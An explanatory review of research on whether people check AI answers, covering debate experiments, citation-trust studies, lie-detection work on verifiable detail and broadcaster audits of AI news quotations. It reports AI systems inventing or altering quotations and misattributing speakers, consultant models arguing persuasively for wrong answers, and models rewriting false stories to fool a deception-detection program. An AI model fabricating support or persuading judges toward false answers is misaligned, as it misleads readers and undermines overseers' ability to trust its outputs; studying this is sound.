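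Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Consultants were especially harmful when they argued against a judge who was already right. In 140 such sessions, only 49.3% of judges kept the correct answer. Both consultants and debaters cited sources, so requiring citations did not by itself protect people from a one-sided case. The comparison doesn't show whether consultants who argued for wrong answers invented support or used real sources selectively.

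Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates in which the experts had no private text. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debater with the false claim had to support it by defending a consistent but false view of the wider topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed, but could also use true facts selectively.

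People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. So debate can help people even when nothing verifies the evidence, perhaps because they can use what they know about the world to judge whether a story is plausible. But they had only two answers to choose from, so 57.6% is not much better than guessing. Khan and colleagues' 88% came from different questions and models, so the whole difference shouldn't be attributed to their quotation check.

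Results for model judges were mixed. In one version of the experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could have been due to chance.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when defending positions that matched their own beliefs. This would give honest debaters an advantage, but it doesn't protect a judge from confabulation or from a model that sincerely believes something false.

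A critic can make a judge less careful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined debates about code and logic problems, where the judge could check the claims. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. It made no difference for two pairs of models. In those pairs, the judges' checking rates fell by tens of percentage points once a critic joined in, and the judges treated the critic's objections as testimony rather than as claims to verify.

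## How often people check details, and how details affect their approval

The break-even calculation depends on how often raters check details and how much an unchecked detail raises their approval. Researchers have measured both, but mostly with search users, students and paid survey participants rather than the raters whose judgments train commercial models.

### Clicks on sources

Google puts an AI-written summary, with links to sources, above many of its search results. In March 2025, 900 American adults let researchers log every web page they visited. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports that they clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search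 Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that this difference remained after adjusting for the wording and length of the query and for each person's habits. The data are observational, so they can't show that the summaries caused people to click less.

The 1% is only a rough measure of how often people check claims. It could be too low, because the researchers counted clicks on only the first three sources and collected the summaries in April, when some may have cited different pages. People could also have checked a claim by searching again. But the figure could be too high, because someone who clicks on a source may only want to read more, and one click is unlikely to be enough to check every detail in a typical 67-word summary. Even if every click on a link was a check, people would have checked on only 9% of visits.

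Someone who looks up a film's running time may not much mind if the answer is wrong, but a rater's job is to judge the answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 undergraduates a task closer to a rater's. The students assessed the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, with instructions that didn't mention the references. They looked at ChatGPT's references most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of 12%. Both rates were below 25% for every system, yet average satisfaction was mostly above four out of five. The sample is too small to compare the systems reliably.

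*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 303 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers. Some participants saw one or five citations per answer, which appeared as numbers until they moved the mouse over them. They moved the mouse over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. This revealed only a web address, so the share of answers that anyone compared with a source was probably even lower. Participants earned two dollars whether they checked or not. Half of them finished within 17 minutes, which means they spent an average of at most about 100 seconds per question, including the time to think of it and type it.

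People checked far more in an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). The researchers gave 199 Prolific participants six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot answered each question first and was wrong half the time. A button opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded the pages that participants visited. 82 participants (41%) visited web pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 (32%) visited no such pages.

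The chatbot had linked to only 1% of those web pages. Participants who doubted an answer nearly always looked elsewhere, so counting only clicks on the chatbot's sources would have missed almost all of their checking. Pew's 1% could underestimate checking for the same reason.

Several things could explain why Yazan and colleagues saw so much checking. Their participants were answering a quiz, earned a small bonus for accuracy, had a search button next to the answer and knew the extension was recording them. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual. Neither Yazan and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues varied pay or time, so comparing the two studies can't show how much pay or time matters.

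Participants were no more likely to check the chatbot's wrong answers than its right ones. Those who generally trusted chatbots more visited fewer outside pages, and the particular question had almost no effect on how many they visited. If raters behave similarly, some could be checking everything and others nothing, which their average checking rate would not show. A developer might then raise that rate more by choosing different raters than by giving the same raters easier questions.

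Some users have no source to check. In one part of the study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT gave sources in only 17 of 48 instances, because it often didn't offer them unprompted and participants rarely asked.

### What people say they do

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues asked 1,503 Americans in May 2025 whether they check AI results, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 13% said they always did.

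This is consistent with Pew's figure, because the survey counts people and the logs count visits. Someone who checks one answer in a hundred can truthfully say they check sometimes. Only 25% of respondents described comparing results with other sources. Others meant that they read the answer for tone, grammar or relevance.

About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious, "absurd" or at odds with what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit gives little protection against errors that are hard to spot, and the same applies to fabricated specifics. One respondent objected to checking at all, writing, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

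Users in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) named fabricated references among their main reasons for checking. When asked what would make them confident without double-checking, they most often requested sources. A citation would partly replace checking for these users, which helps them only if the citation is genuine and supports the claim.

Raters who label training data might check details more or less often than any of these groups. A company can tell them to open every source and stop hiring those who don't, but it can also give them too little time to check, as with Wen and colleagues' evaluators. None of these studies recorded how often raters open sources while labeling data for a commercial model.

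### Approval for citations

Researchers train models on human judgments such as the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors, which supplied the data for Wen and colleagues' general reward model. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) opened a new section of the site for models that can search the web. Between March and May 2025, they collected 12,652 votes in which users compared two answers to their own question. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate which features of an answer were associated with winning.

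| The answer has more | Coefficient | Chance of winning the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.334 | 58% |
| Citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims that the cited page supports | 0.285 | 57% |
| Claims to which the cited page is irrelevant | 0.273 | 57% |

The last column converts each coefficient into an answer's chance of winning when it leads the other answer by one unit on the paper's normalized scale and the two are otherwise equal. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as much extra approval as citations that supported the claim. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

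The figures for supporting and irrelevant citations come from about 800 conversations. A language model compared each cited claim in them with the page cited for it. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the irrelevant citations and found that models had invented a connection between the claim and the source, or stated an inference that went slightly beyond the text. Some of these cases would count as fabricated specifics.

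The results are correlations. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also cover more ground, and users may have voted for them for that reason. Three experts judged 100 of the same comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68% of the time, against 50% by chance, so the users weren't voting at random. Miroyan and colleagues don't report whether voters opened the sources. But voters who had opened them would have had a reason to mark down answers with irrelevant citations, and the votes show no sign of this.

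Ding and colleagues' experiment is better suited to showing cause, because they assigned citations at random. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. The citations were real search results for the answer for some participants, and pages retrieved for other people's questions for the rest.

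After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but by their figures the increase was only about 0.13 points, and those two estimates each have a standard error of about 0.09. Their regression also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

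The gap of 0.27 points is hard to explain. A random citation looked exactly like a relevant one until a participant moved the mouse over it, which happened for about a tenth of the answers. If those answers accounted for the whole gap, their ratings would have had to fall by nearly three points. But when participants checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Part of the gap may therefore reflect chance differences between the people in the two groups. The experiment provides reasonable evidence that citations raise trust a little, but weak evidence about how much their relevance matters.

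Participants who checked citations gave lower ratings, and they trusted answers whose random citations they had checked no more than answers without citations. The break-even calculation assumes the same about a caught invention, but participants chose for themselves whether to check, so distrust may have caused the checking rather than resulted from it. Checking a random citation didn't noticeably lower their trust in the next few answers, so any penalty applied only to the answer they checked.

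### Approval for concrete detail and tone

Neither study tests how an invented number or name affects people's approval of an answer. Miroyan and colleagues came closer in another comparison. They entered two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the general arena, one with web search and one without, and switched off in-text citations so that these wouldn't influence the vote. Users preferred the version with search on factual questions (p = 0.012), although neither version clearly won across all 544 votes. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that answers based on web pages typically contain "precise data, statistics, dates, names".

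Users may have liked the precision, but they may also have recognized that the answers were more accurate or up to date. To separate these effects, researchers could add an invented figure to one of two otherwise identical answers, and vary whether raters have the source and enough time to check it. This would measure how much approval the figure gains when nobody checks it and how much it loses when someone discovers it was invented.

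Earlier work on tone suggests that features unrelated to accuracy can win approval. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness of answers from models of the time. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted how they rated errors. In their overall scores, they gave too little weight to factual accuracy.

Yazan and colleagues found a related effect with a more recent model, GPT-4.1. They had a chatbot rewrite its answers in a friendly style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!". When the answer was wrong, the friendly version roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with it (p = 0.03). Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the tone when explaining how they had decided what to trust.

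Readers can also overlook what an answer plainly states. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 crowdworkers who spoke English, German or Chinese rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply to a student who had repeated them. When the reply explicitly called the statement false, only 46.7% of English speakers' final ratings and 43.8% of German speakers' described it as inaccurate. When the correction was indirect, about 29% did in both languages. Among Chinese speakers, explicit refutation didn't reliably change beliefs.

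The replies to such requests averaged about 47 lines, and the correction took up two or three of them. The crowdworkers were also busy picking out search terms for the student to use. The study didn't test whether people notice invented details or open sources. Still, people who miss an explicit correction in a reply are unlikely to notice that one of its figures differs from a figure in another document.

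### Whether checking makes people more accurate

More checking helps only if it exposes errors. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who visited more web pages were no more accurate, partly because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. For each question, they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For the biodiversity question, this was Venezuela. A participant who checked Wikipedia could have found a list that ranks Venezuela above Colombia, the correct answer.

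Participants who generally consulted more of the other AI tools were more accurate than those who consulted fewer, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting other tools as a strategy. But their analysis also found that the same person did no better on questions where they used more tools than usual, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who consults several tools rather than from consulting them.

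*Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) reports a similarly weak link in a laboratory study in which 22 people each completed four search tasks. The correlation between using at least one verification tactic and answering correctly was 0.03. The most common tactic was to judge subjectively whether to trust the information, without comparing it with anything else. Participants who used only the chatbot hardly verified anything.

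Opening sources looks more useful in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In 11 cases, participants submitted a correct answer after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those they had checked sources. The seven cases don't show how often checking works, though, because other participants checked sources and still accepted a wrong answer. One participant lost confidence when some links didn't open or led to irrelevant pages.

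Attempts to encourage checking have had mixed results. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that warned chatbot users about risks during their conversations. The researchers predicted that people would verify more in the week with the warnings than in the week before, but participants reported verifying less. Most later said they verified more once the tool was gone. These self-reports conflict, and logs would be needed to tell which is right.

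Supplying links may not be enough either. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) compared several ways of helping people in three countries tell true claims from false ones. The version based on links improved their judgment by 0.019 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A chatbot improved it by 0.097, a small but statistically significant gain. All the versions, including the one based on links, made people slightly less willing to share false claims.

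Designers can make checking less work. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed interviewees designs in which clicking a citation opens a panel with the relevant excerpt from the source. A reader of the bus answer could then see the word "cannot" without opening the council's report. Interviews can't show how often people would use such a panel, and the panel would help only if the software picked the right excerpt.

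The largest gains in accuracy came from having AI do much of the checking. In *Althea* (2026), an experiment with an AI fact-checking assistant, participants' accuracy in judging claims rose by about 27 percentage points after one use, compared with 0.4 points in the control group. The gain was similar whether the assistant summarized the evidence or let people explore it. Participants' confidence also rose by about a fifth of the scale, so an assistant that invented its evidence could make people more confident in wrong judgments.

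## Checkable detail in research on human lying

Readers rarely open the sources behind an AI answer, yet citations slightly raise their trust in it. They may also take a precise figure or a named expert as a sign that the writer knows the subject, which is often a fair assumption about a human writer. Psychologists who study lying have found that true accounts tend to contain more detail than invented ones, but the reasons involve human memory and the fear of getting caught.

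### Why honest speakers give more detail

Someone who spent an hour in a park can recall what they saw and heard, where things were and what happened first. According to *reality monitoring*, a theory from memory research, memories of real events contain more of these sensory and contextual details than memories of imagined ones. An honest speaker only has to recall the details, whereas a liar has to invent each one and keep it consistent with the rest of the story.

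Liars also face a dilemma, which Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) describe in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*. A story with few details sounds evasive, but each extra detail gives an investigator something that could expose the lie. One solution is to give details that nobody can check. In their example, a smoker in a park lights a cigarette, is frightened by a rabbit and drops the cigarette on wet grass. The scene is vivid, but there is no witness, receipt or camera to confirm it.

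The break-even calculation for raters also applies to suspects. A suspect who names a false witness may gain some credibility but risks conviction. L is then much larger than g, so even a small chance of a check should deter the lie.

Researchers usually report the gap between truth tellers and liars as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. At d = 0.5, a randomly chosen truth teller scores higher than a randomly chosen liar about 64% of the time, compared with 50% at d = 0. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, give d = 0.55 for the total number of details, the best of the often-studied verbal cues. They add that practitioners frequently tell them this cue is no use, partly because nobody can count the details in an interview.

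### The verifiability approach

Nahari, Vrij and Fisher built a method on the liar's dilemma, the *verifiability approach*. Coders who don't know whether a statement is true go through it in two steps:

1. They mark each detail about what the speaker perceived or did, where things were, and when or in what order events happened.
2. They count a detail as verifiable if it concerns something the speaker did with an identifiable person, something an identifiable person witnessed, or something that a document, recording or security camera may have captured.

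In a practice statement that Verschuere and colleagues publish, a student describes choosing a tempeh sandwich at a cafeteria stand. The coders knew the time and place, so they treated the person at the counter as an identifiable witness. They did not count the student's remark about feeling overwhelmed, because it describes an emotion.

Coders count a detail, such as a named witness, as "verifiable" if someone could check it, but they never contact the witness themselves. The method therefore depends on liars being reluctant to offer such details. A liar who invented a witness would score as well as an honest person who named a real one.

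In *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) asked 38 people to write about their activities during a recent half-hour, some truthfully and some falsely. The liars gave as many unverifiable details as the truth tellers but fewer verifiable ones.

Their next experiment, in *The verifiability approach*, compared 44 liars, who had stolen an exam on a university campus as a mock crime, with 43 innocent people. The researchers warned half of the participants beforehand that verifiability would matter. In the warned group, truth tellers gave an average of 17.9 verifiable details and liars gave 7.0 (d = 1.14). The warning seemed to make the method more accurate, because truth tellers responded by adding checkable details and liars did not. Many other lie-detection methods are vulnerable to people who know how they work.

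Harvey, Vrij and colleagues (2017), in *Extending the verifiability approach framework*, found a similar difference when they interviewed 48 truth tellers and 48 liars twice. Only the truth tellers added verifiable details the second time, most clearly after the interviewers explained why such details mattered. The liars preferred to keep their story the same.

### Replications and doubts

Verschuere and colleagues repeated the exam experiment with 72 people in the Netherlands and warned all of them. They published their hypotheses and coding rules in advance.

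| Average number of details | Truth tellers | Liars | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable, original experiment | 17.9 | 7.0 | 1.14 |
| Verifiable, replication | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable, replication | 17.6 | 13.8 | 0.38 |
| All details, replication | 24.8 | 17.6 | 0.80 |

Truth tellers again gave more verifiable details, but the effect was less than half the original size. Participants described 15 minutes of activity rather than 30, which may have left truth tellers with less to report. The total number of details separated the groups better than the number of verifiable ones, as it had in the original data (d = 1.56), so coding which details are verifiable may not be worth the extra work.

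Liars gave fewer details of both kinds, checkable and uncheckable. This fits the idea that inventing details takes effort, but not the idea that liars replace checkable details with ones nobody can check.

Only 46% of participants thought anyone was likely to check their statement. The effect was slightly larger among them (d = 0.64), as expected if fear of checking matters, but the group was too small for a firm conclusion. The experiment also couldn't measure the effect of the warning, since everyone received it.

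Two meta-analyses found average effects close to the replication's. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) gives d = 0.49 from 28 estimates, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.74. The effect was larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi and smaller when speakers had an incentive to appear credible. In *The Verifiability Approach*, Palena, Caso and colleagues combined 20 estimates from 1,532 people and found an effect of 0.42 (Hedges' g, a measure similar to d). Its size depended on whether speakers knew that verifiable details mattered and on the type of statement.

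At these effect sizes, many liars give more checkable details than many truth tellers. Independent evidence was also scarce. All 13 reports in a 2020 review had at least one of the method's three inventors among their authors. Verschuere and colleagues believed their study might be the first fully independent test.

Liars can also make claims that look verifiable but aren't. In *It wasn't me, check the cameras!* (2023), participants imagined being suspects in minor crimes and chose a response to convince the police of their innocence. Those playing guilty suspects were more likely than those playing innocent ones to choose a response that only seemed verifiable over one that was plainly unverifiable. Because police have limited resources, they might drop a minor case if the suspect's story sounds easy to confirm. An invented reference falsely reassures readers in the same way, because it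 looks easy to check.

### Judging by detail alone

People are poor at detecting lies in ordinary conditions. A meta-analysis covering 24,483 people found them only about four percentage points better than guessing. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would do better if they judged a statement only by how detailed it was.

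In two of the nine studies, people read alibis from students who had either gone about their business on campus or staged the theft of an exam. People who judged honesty directly were right 50% to 52% of the time. Ratings of detail alone classified 65% to 67% of the statements correctly, and ratings of verifiability 69% to 70%. Rating detail also worked when people knew they were looking for lies. Judging by how often speakers looked away was much less useful.

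The highest accuracy came from a small study of live interviews. Four interviewers rated 23 honest and 21 lying participants for detail on a scale from 0 to 10, and judged anyone who scored six or more to be telling the truth. They correctly classified 91% of the honest participants and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall.

The last two studies compared detail alone with four cues: detail, emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of memory gaps. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025) repeated both comparisons with 549 people.

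| Instruction | Original accuracy | Accuracy in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Detail alone, without a fixed decision rule | 58.9% | 62.4% |
| Four cues, in the same study | 54.3% | 64.2% |
| Detail alone, with a fixed decision rule | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| Four cues, in the same study | 59.1% | 64.2% |

The replication had only one four-cue group, so its 64.2% appears twice. Zickfeld and Elbæk count the comparison with a fixed rule as replicated and the other as not. Even in the fixed-rule comparison, the advantage of using detail alone shrank from 7.3 points to 2.8, and in their Bayesian analysis, the data were almost equally likely with or without a real difference. Detail still helped people do better than chance, but the evidence that they should ignore the other cues is weaker.

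The cue is also less useful for some kinds of story. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used 505 written stories about personal events. The honest writers had lived through the event, while the others had invented a story from someone else's short summary. A randomly chosen true story received a higher detail rating than a randomly chosen false one 58% of the time, compared with 71% to 72% for the campus alibis. The summaries may have helped the liars by giving them real events to build on.

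In all these experiments, people described recent events in their own lives, and the researchers told the liars to lie. Verschuere and colleagues warn that liars with more at stake might add details to seem credible, and that other cues may work better for material such as fake news. The results therefore don't show that a statistic is a sign of accuracy in a human-written article, let alone in an AI answer.

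### Trivial detail in court

Details that have little to do with the question can also persuade people. In *Trivial persuasion in the courtroom* (1989), Bell and Loftus had mock jurors read cases in which eyewitnesses for the two sides contradicted each other. In a civil case, the amount of detail in each side's testimony affected how credible the jurors found the witnesses and how they divided the blame. In a robbery and murder case, the amount of detail from the prosecution's witness influenced their judgments of guilt.

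Some jurors said that a witness who remembered minor details must also have a good memory of the culprit's face. That inference may be wrong even for honest witnesses. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* summarizes work by Wells and Leippe in which people who had correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately than those who had picked the wrong person.

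Later tests have been less consistent. Psychology and Society also reports that Bell and Jones (1994) found no statistically significant effect of minor details on judgments of honesty in four studies. Trivial detail might make a witness seem to remember better without making them seem more honest, which would reconcile these results. Likewise, a reader who sees "34%" in an AI answer may conclude that the assistant has looked up the trial without considering whether it is honest.

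The effect also depends on the setting. GPB, a public broadcaster in the US state of Georgia, reports on a study by Azimi, Chan and Krasnikov in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Long, informative negative reviews tended to convince them, but long positive reviews made them suspicious.

### What a detail is worth as evidence

How much a detail should change a reader's mind depends on how often such details appear in true statements compared with false ones:

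odds of truth after seeing the detail = odds before × (share of true statements with the detail / share of false statements with it)

The *likelihood ratio* is the share of true statements that contain a checkable detail divided by the share of false statements that do. Suppose that 70% of people's true statements and 40% of their false ones contain such a detail. The ratio is 1.75, so a reader who thought a statement was 50% likely to be true, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to odds of 1.75 to 1, or about 64%, after seeing one. If a language model includes such a detail in 90% of its true statements and 90% of its false ones, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 50%.

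These percentages are illustrative. In the live interviews, where "detail" means a rating of six or more, the real figures were 91% for honest participants and 33% for liars.

| Speaker | True statements with the detail | False statements with the detail | Chance of truth if it is present | Chance of truth if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person (illustrative) | 70% | 40% | 64% | 33% |
| Language model (illustrative) | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
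| People in the live interviews | 91% | 33% | 73% | 12% |

The last two columns assume that the reader starts at 50%. With only 44 participants, the interview figures are imprecise.

A model could have a ratio near 1 because it faces few of the pressures that hold back human liars. Writing "34%" takes it no more effort than writing "a lot", and it has no memory of the bus trial that would make a true figure easier to produce than a false one. It also has no investigator to face, unless its training includes checks for invented details.

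If the ratio is 1 and an assistant answers 80% of a certain kind of question correctly, a reader who sees a statistic should still put the chance that the answer is right at 80%. The ratio could also fall below 1 if an assistant padded its wrong answers with invented support. If it included a statistic in 90% of its wrong answers and 80% of its right ones, a reader who started at 50% should lower that estimate to 47% on seeing a statistic.

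Checking a detail restores much of its lost value as evidence. Suppose a reader can confirm the main supporting detail for 80% of an assistant's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Confirmation is then eight times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one, so it raises a 50% estimate that the answer is right to 89%. The 10% covers wrong answers supported by real details, such as the genuine quotations that dishonest consultants used in the debate experiments.

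### Tests on text that a model has written

A few researchers have tested these cues on model-written text, mostly by having a model rewrite human stories. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked people and a language model to rewrite false stories so that a program trained to tell true stories from false ones would classify them as true, and to rewrite true stories so that it would classify them as false. They then used other software to measure how the rewriting had changed the cues that theories of lying predict.

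People's rewrites showed more signs of remembered experience when they wanted a story to seem true and fewer when they wanted it to seem false, as reality monitoring predicts. The model's rewrites showed more of these signs in both cases. It was better than people at making lies look true to the program, but it almost always failed to make true stories look false.

If a model adds the marks of a true memory whatever its task, those marks are weak evidence that the story is true. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that the model has not learned the statistical differences between deceptive and honest accounts, possibly because its training treated honesty as factual accuracy. They did not test that explanation. The program also rated false stories as more truthful when the model was asked only to paraphrase them, with no mention of deception. Someone who uses an assistant just to polish a false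 account could accidentally make such software more likely to rate it as true.

Detail still distinguished true stories from false ones in one of Kleinberg and colleagues' tests. They had a model rewrite the false stories and asked people to rate the results for detail. The ratings no longer separated true stories from false ones when the model had written for human readers, but when it had written to fool a computer program, they worked about as well as they had on the original human stories. The true stories were longer on average in both tests, so length alone can't explain the difference.

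Kleinberg and colleagues had a model rewrite only the lies, so their readers compared those with true stories in people's own words. The model might have added detail to the true stories too if it had rewritten them. Pfründer and colleagues had the model rewrite both truths and lies, but a program judged the results. Neither experiment shows how well people can use detail to tell truths from lies when a model has written everything they read.

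In *I Slept Like a Baby*, Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues compare honest human hotel reviews, dishonest human ones and reviews by ChatGPT. They regard the ChatGPT reviews as inherently deceptive because the system has never stayed in a hotel. On that view, there are no true ChatGPT reviews to compare with the false ones, which makes it impossible to calculate a likelihood ratio.

Researchers could count the specifics in an assistant's right and wrong answers to similar questions, but they would first need to change the verifiability scheme. Dr Helena Marwick is a named person someone could try to contact, and the quotation from the council's report refers to a document someone could open. A coder who followed the original rules without looking either up would count both in the answer's favour.

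## Audits of quotations in AI answers about the news

Auditors of AI answers about the news open the cited article and search for the quoted words, whereas coders who use the verifiability approach don't look details up. In the largest audit of this kind, journalists found significant problems with the quotations in 128 (12%) of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) collected the answers in May and June 2025 and published the results that October in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

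There seems to be no newer count. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers the EBU's July 2026 call for rules on AI-generated news, still gave the figures from October 2025. The 12% comes from products that have since changed a great deal. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time, and OpenAI had replaced that model as the default before the results came out.

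### How the broadcasters tested the assistants

The BBC first ran its own study, published in February 2025. It asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. According to Owen (2025), the BBC gave the assistants access to its website during the study, and BBC journalists with expertise in the topics reviewed the answers. Of 362 answers, 51% had a significant problem of some kind.

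For the international study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the same four assistants in 14 languages. The 30 core questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The EBU and the BBC chose questions that most of the broadcasters had covered, regardless of difficulty, so that the assistants would have articles to draw on. Each broadcaster asked every question in a new chat, starting with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible." Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI assistants from their websites, but they lifted the blocks while collecting answers. They tested the free versions of the assistants, which most people probably use.

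In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which assistant had written them. If an answer contained a direct quotation, they compared it with the cited source and checked that the answer named the right speaker. They could report no issues, some issues or significant issues, or say they didn't know. An issue was significant if it materially affected that aspect of the answer, so a harmless change of wording would count only as "some issues".

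### What the 12% is a share of

| Assistant | Answers | Answers with quotations | Some issues | Significant issues | Share with significant issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 675 | 190 | 43 | 8 | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 262 | 65 | 28 | 11% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 311 | 80 | 33 | 11% |
| Gemini | 675 | 290 | 103 | 59 | 20% |
| All four | 2,709 | 1,053 | 291 | 128 | 12% |

The last column is a share of the answers that contained quotations. An answer counts once however many of its quotations are wrong, so the 12% is not a share of quotations. Suppose each of the 1,053 answers contained three quotations. Then between 4% and 12% of all quotations would be faulty, depending on whether each of the 128 problem answers had one faulty quotation or three. The EBU gives no count of individual quotations, so nobody can work out the true share from its results.

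Only 39% of the answers quoted anyone, so the 128 make up 4.7% of all answers. Including minor problems raises the total to 419, or 40% of the answers with quotations, but the journalists saw no material effect in the additional 291.

In the BBC's first study, 13% of the AI answers that quoted BBC articles included a quotation that was altered or did not exist in the article. Research Live's *BBC research finds 'significant issues' over accuracy of AI responses* reports this figure as a share of quotations. Press Gazette gives the counts as eight such quotations and 62 answers that quoted the BBC, and the 13% is eight divided by 62. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 23%.

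The 13% and the later 12% can't be read as a trend because the two studies counted different things. The BBC counted quotations that were altered or missing, while the international study counted only significant problems but included quotations with the wrong speaker. The BBC also compared its own answers from the two rounds on broader measures. The share with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, a larger drop than chance would explain. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance given the sample sizes of 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

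Some of the improvement may also come from easier questions. The organizers had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which the assistants are known to handle poorly. On the other hand, the BBC used professional or business versions of three of the four assistants in the first round and free versions in the second.

Gemini had the highest rate of significant quotation problems but the lowest rate of significant problems on the general accuracy question (14% of its answers, against 16% to 20% for the others), so quotation problems can occur separately from other factual errors. Its quotation rate may be high partly because 42% of its answers linked to no specific page. The journalists judged each quotation against the source cited for it, so a quotation with a missing or wrong link could fail even if the person had said those words.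 They also replied "don't know" for 29 of Gemini's 290 answers with quotations, compared with 22 for the other three assistants combined.

### Invented, altered, joined and misattributed words

The EBU doesn't say how many of the 128 answers contained invented quotations and how many contained altered ones, but the faults in its published examples vary considerably.

The German broadcaster ZDF asked Gemini whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator. Gemini replied that people describe Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", but the source it cited doesn't contain that phrase. Gemini didn't name anyone who had said it, so readers couldn't check the quotation by looking up the speaker. The EBU says the quotation "appears to be fabricated", though someone may have used the phrase elsewhere.

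Other quotations come from a real source but get a few words wrong. When Gemini quoted a Radio France segment about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute, it changed the tense and added "non, non" at the end. These changes were minor, but Gemini also made the worse mistake of presenting the segment, which was satire, as reporting. An exact quotation would have misled readers just as much.

An assistant can also run two statements together, which seems to be how ChatGPT came to attribute the phrase "stupid trade war" to Justin Trudeau. Several news outlets had written that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only that word in quotation marks. Radio-Canada's reviewer thought ChatGPT had probably picked up the phrase from them. If so, it moved the reporters' words "trade war" inside the quotation marks.

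AI assistants can attribute real quotations to the wrong speaker. Gemini stated that "according to VRT NWS", a Belgian news service, the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia. The service had been quoting Tom Simonts, a financial economist, so the answer made a public broadcaster appear to praise a company. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* includes a subtler case, in which Perplexity attributed a statement about Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes to a "commentator", omitting the relevant fact that the speaker was a cousin of the US vice-president, JD Vance.

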